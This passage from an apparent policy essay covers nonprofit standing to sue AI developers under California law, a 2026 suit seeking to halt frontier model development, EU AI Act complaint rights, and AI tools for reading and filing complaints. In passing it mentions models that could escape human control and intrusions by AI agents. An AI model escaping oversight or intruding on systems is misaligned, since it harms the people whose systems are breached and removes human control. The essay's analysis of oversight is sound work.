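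In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court gave nonprofits a way to meet this requirement. Aetna, a health insurer, had pressed doctors in its network to stop referring patients to providers outside it. The association estimated that its staff spent 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy and advising doctors. The court held that staff time can count as lost money or property if an organization spends it responding to a practice that threatens its genuine, existing mission, but that time spent preparing the lawsuit doesn't count.

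Watchdog groups have a harder time establishing standing in federal court. In 2024, the US Supreme Court ruled in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* that an organization cannot "spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against a policy. A watchdog group with a claim under California law therefore has good reason to prefer a state court.

### The suit to freeze AI development

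On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, Elon Musk's AI company, in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, 2026). They want the court to bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best model (Athrappully, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, 2026).

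To establish standing, the groups say the dangers of each company's models have forced them to divert resources from other planned work, according to Boston 25 News. Hayes quotes their description of "near-daily crises" in *Nonprofits Allege OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic Can't Control Their AI*.

They argue that the companies' conduct is unfair because it goes against the state's public policies of developing frontier AI safely, preventing public nuisances and protecting computers from unauthorized access. They rely heavily on the companies' own statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes very badly at one in four. In a securities filing two days before the lawsuit, Anthropic said that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The groups also cite recent intrusions by AI agents and a California law that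 bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI acted autonomously.

The companies are likely to dispute standing first. They can argue that a group whose purpose is to campaign about AI would have spent the money anyway. That would be a bigger problem for The Alliance for Secure AI than for Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online and may find it easier to name projects it had to postpone. The groups may also need to connect their spending to each defendant. OpenAI caused the money spent responding to the Hugging Face attack, but it's hard to blame Google for it.

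If the groups do have standing, the companies can argue that the legislature has already decided how to regulate frontier AI, because SB 53 requires disclosure, doesn't forbid building more capable models, and leaves its penalties to the attorney general. *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999) weakens this argument. In that case, the California Supreme Court held that the unfair competition law can't be used against conduct that another law permits, but that a law doesn't permit conduct merely by failing to ban it. Nothing in SB 53 clearly permits developers to impose catastrophic risks on the public.

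The size of the request may be a bigger obstacle. The groups have lost some staff time, but they are asking a state judge to halt the main work of five of the world's leading AI developers. California judges sometimes decline to hear unfair competition cases that would require them to set complicated economic policy. A judge would also have to decide whether a new model counts as "more capable" if it is better at programming but no better at biology. The order would not bind other developers. Supporters of a freeze can reply that if the risk is as high as the companies' leaders have said, waiting for a better forum is also dangerous.

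As of November, the companies had not yet presented their arguments in the case. Meta declined to comment, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Florida's request for an order against OpenAI was also pending. Florida and California don't have to prove that they diverted staff time, so their cases are more likely to reach the question of whether the companies broke the law.

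Proposition 64 requires plaintiffs who sue for the public's benefit to show that they lost money or property themselves. The four nonprofits sued because they fear a catastrophe, but their standing depends on what they spent on staff. Lycurgus had a similar problem in Athens, where he prosecuted for the city's sake but still discussed personal enmity.

### Who pays the watchdogs

The nonprofits won't make a profit even if they win. Private plaintiffs under the unfair competition law can get court orders and refunds, but not damages. If they win and the case benefited the public, a California court can make the losing side pay their legal fees. A group that makes a successful complaint under SB 53 receives nothing. If the law offered a 20% bounty, the group would receive $600,000 from a $3 million penalty, enough to employ several people for a year.

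These groups therefore depend on donations and grants. Public Citizen asks supporters to become members, donate shares or leave it money in their wills. Fundraising has the same free-rider problem as monitoring.

A rich donor or a foundation can solve this problem by paying for everyone, as Olson's account of large stakes predicts. But a group with one main donor may collapse if that donor loses interest, and its opponents will ask whose interests it serves. OpenAI raised that question when it subpoenaed its critics, including Encode, which had three employees, according to Fortune (2025). The subpoenas also embarrassed OpenAI. Its head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

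### Complaints under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is more open to complaints than SB 53, but mainly to complaints about AI systems. Article 85 lets any person or organization with grounds to think someone has broken the act complain to a national market surveillance authority, even if they haven't suffered a loss. A campaign group could use this to report, for example, an employer's recruitment software.

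The authority must take the complaint into account, but the act doesn't guarantee the person a decision. Under the EU's data protection law, by contrast, people can complain only about the use of their own data, but they can go to court if the authority ignores them for three months.

The AI Office in Brussels oversees general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under Article 89, only downstream providers, meaning companies that build someone else's model into their own products, have a formal right to complain. A startup that sells a legal assistant based on GPT-6 Astra could file a complaint about Astra, but a group like the Midas Project could only write a letter, which the office would have no specific duty to consider.

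Downstream providers have a concentrated stake and technical knowledge, so they should be good at noticing some violations. A startup will soon realize if a developer hasn't supplied the documentation it needs. But the startup has much less reason to investigate whether the model could escape human control, and it may not want to antagonize a supplier it depends on.

The act partly makes up for this with a panel of independent scientists, which can formally alert the AI Office if it suspects a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice, which helps them show that they comply with the act, also send the office detailed safety reports on their riskiest models. OpenAI uses the same Frontier Governance Framework in Europe and California, so EU officials may be able to see whether it assigned the tiers that the Midas Project couldn't find.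 The EU relies more on police patrols for these models, while California publishes more and leaves watchdogs to raise the alarm.

### Using AI to read the documents

Safety frameworks and AI laws are long, and AI can help people read them. *AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that shows what such help might look like. The system is free to explore and holds 3,653 versions of AI laws, bills and policies, or about 278,000 pages. Users can ask a question in ordinary language, open the passage behind each statement in the answer and draft changes to a bill.

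The system was tested on 360 questions for which it first had to find the right documents. It retrieved an average of 83% of the relevant passages, compared with 80.5% for the best alternative. On an easier test, in which the documents were chosen in advance, it retrieved 99.1%.

These figures matter for a complaint like the Midas Project's, which alleges an omission. Suppose a group checks 100 safety reports that each state the required risk level in a single passage. A tool that finds 83% of such passages would wrongly report 17 omissions, while a tool that finds 99.1% would wrongly report about one. A watchdog usually knows which report to check, so the higher figure may be closer to what it can expect. The watchdog would still need someone to read the report before accusing a company of breaking the law.

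People may not check the sources they are given. When Gaikwad and colleagues asked 24 people to explore two unfamiliar AI bills with the system, the participants took citations as a sign of reliability but rarely opened them. Many of their suggestions were still useful, such as asking what a bill covered and who would enforce it. The study tested whether people could understand and question proposed laws, not whether they could prove a violation. The researchers deliberately left out legal advice and enforcement tracking.

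AI also reduces the work of drafting complaints. If preparing one took an hour instead of two weeks, a volunteer could do what now takes a paid employee. Groups with few staff would benefit most, and one volunteer who checked every new safety report could be enough to catch an omission.

### Too many complaints

When complaints take little effort to file, investigators can also miss more of the valid ones. Suppose an attorney general's office receives 20 complaints a year about AI developers, of which 10 are valid, and has time to investigate 100. It will find all 10. If AI tools raise the total to 2,000, of which 50 are valid, and the office picks 100 at random, it can expect to find only two or three.

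People sent regulators fake comments in bulk even before chatbots could write them. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally, and received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including more than 7 million from a single college student and millions more from a campaign that broadband companies funded. An AI developer could likewise flood a regulator with weak complaints about its rivals, or about itself, to hide a serious complaint.

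In Lupia and McCubbins's model, the effort behind a complaint signals that it is credible. AI weakens that signal, but officials can verify complaints instead, and some are very easy to verify. An official can open the report on GPT-6 Astra and see within minutes whether it gives a tier for loss of control, regardless of who complained or how little effort they made. The office could require every complaint to quote the promise and link to the document that breaks it, and could use AI to reject complaints with inaccurate quotations.

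This kind of filter wouldn't help with an anonymous claim that a company skipped a safety test, because the evidence is inside the company. Officials would still have to judge the person making the claim, and they could no longer learn much from how well a letter is written.
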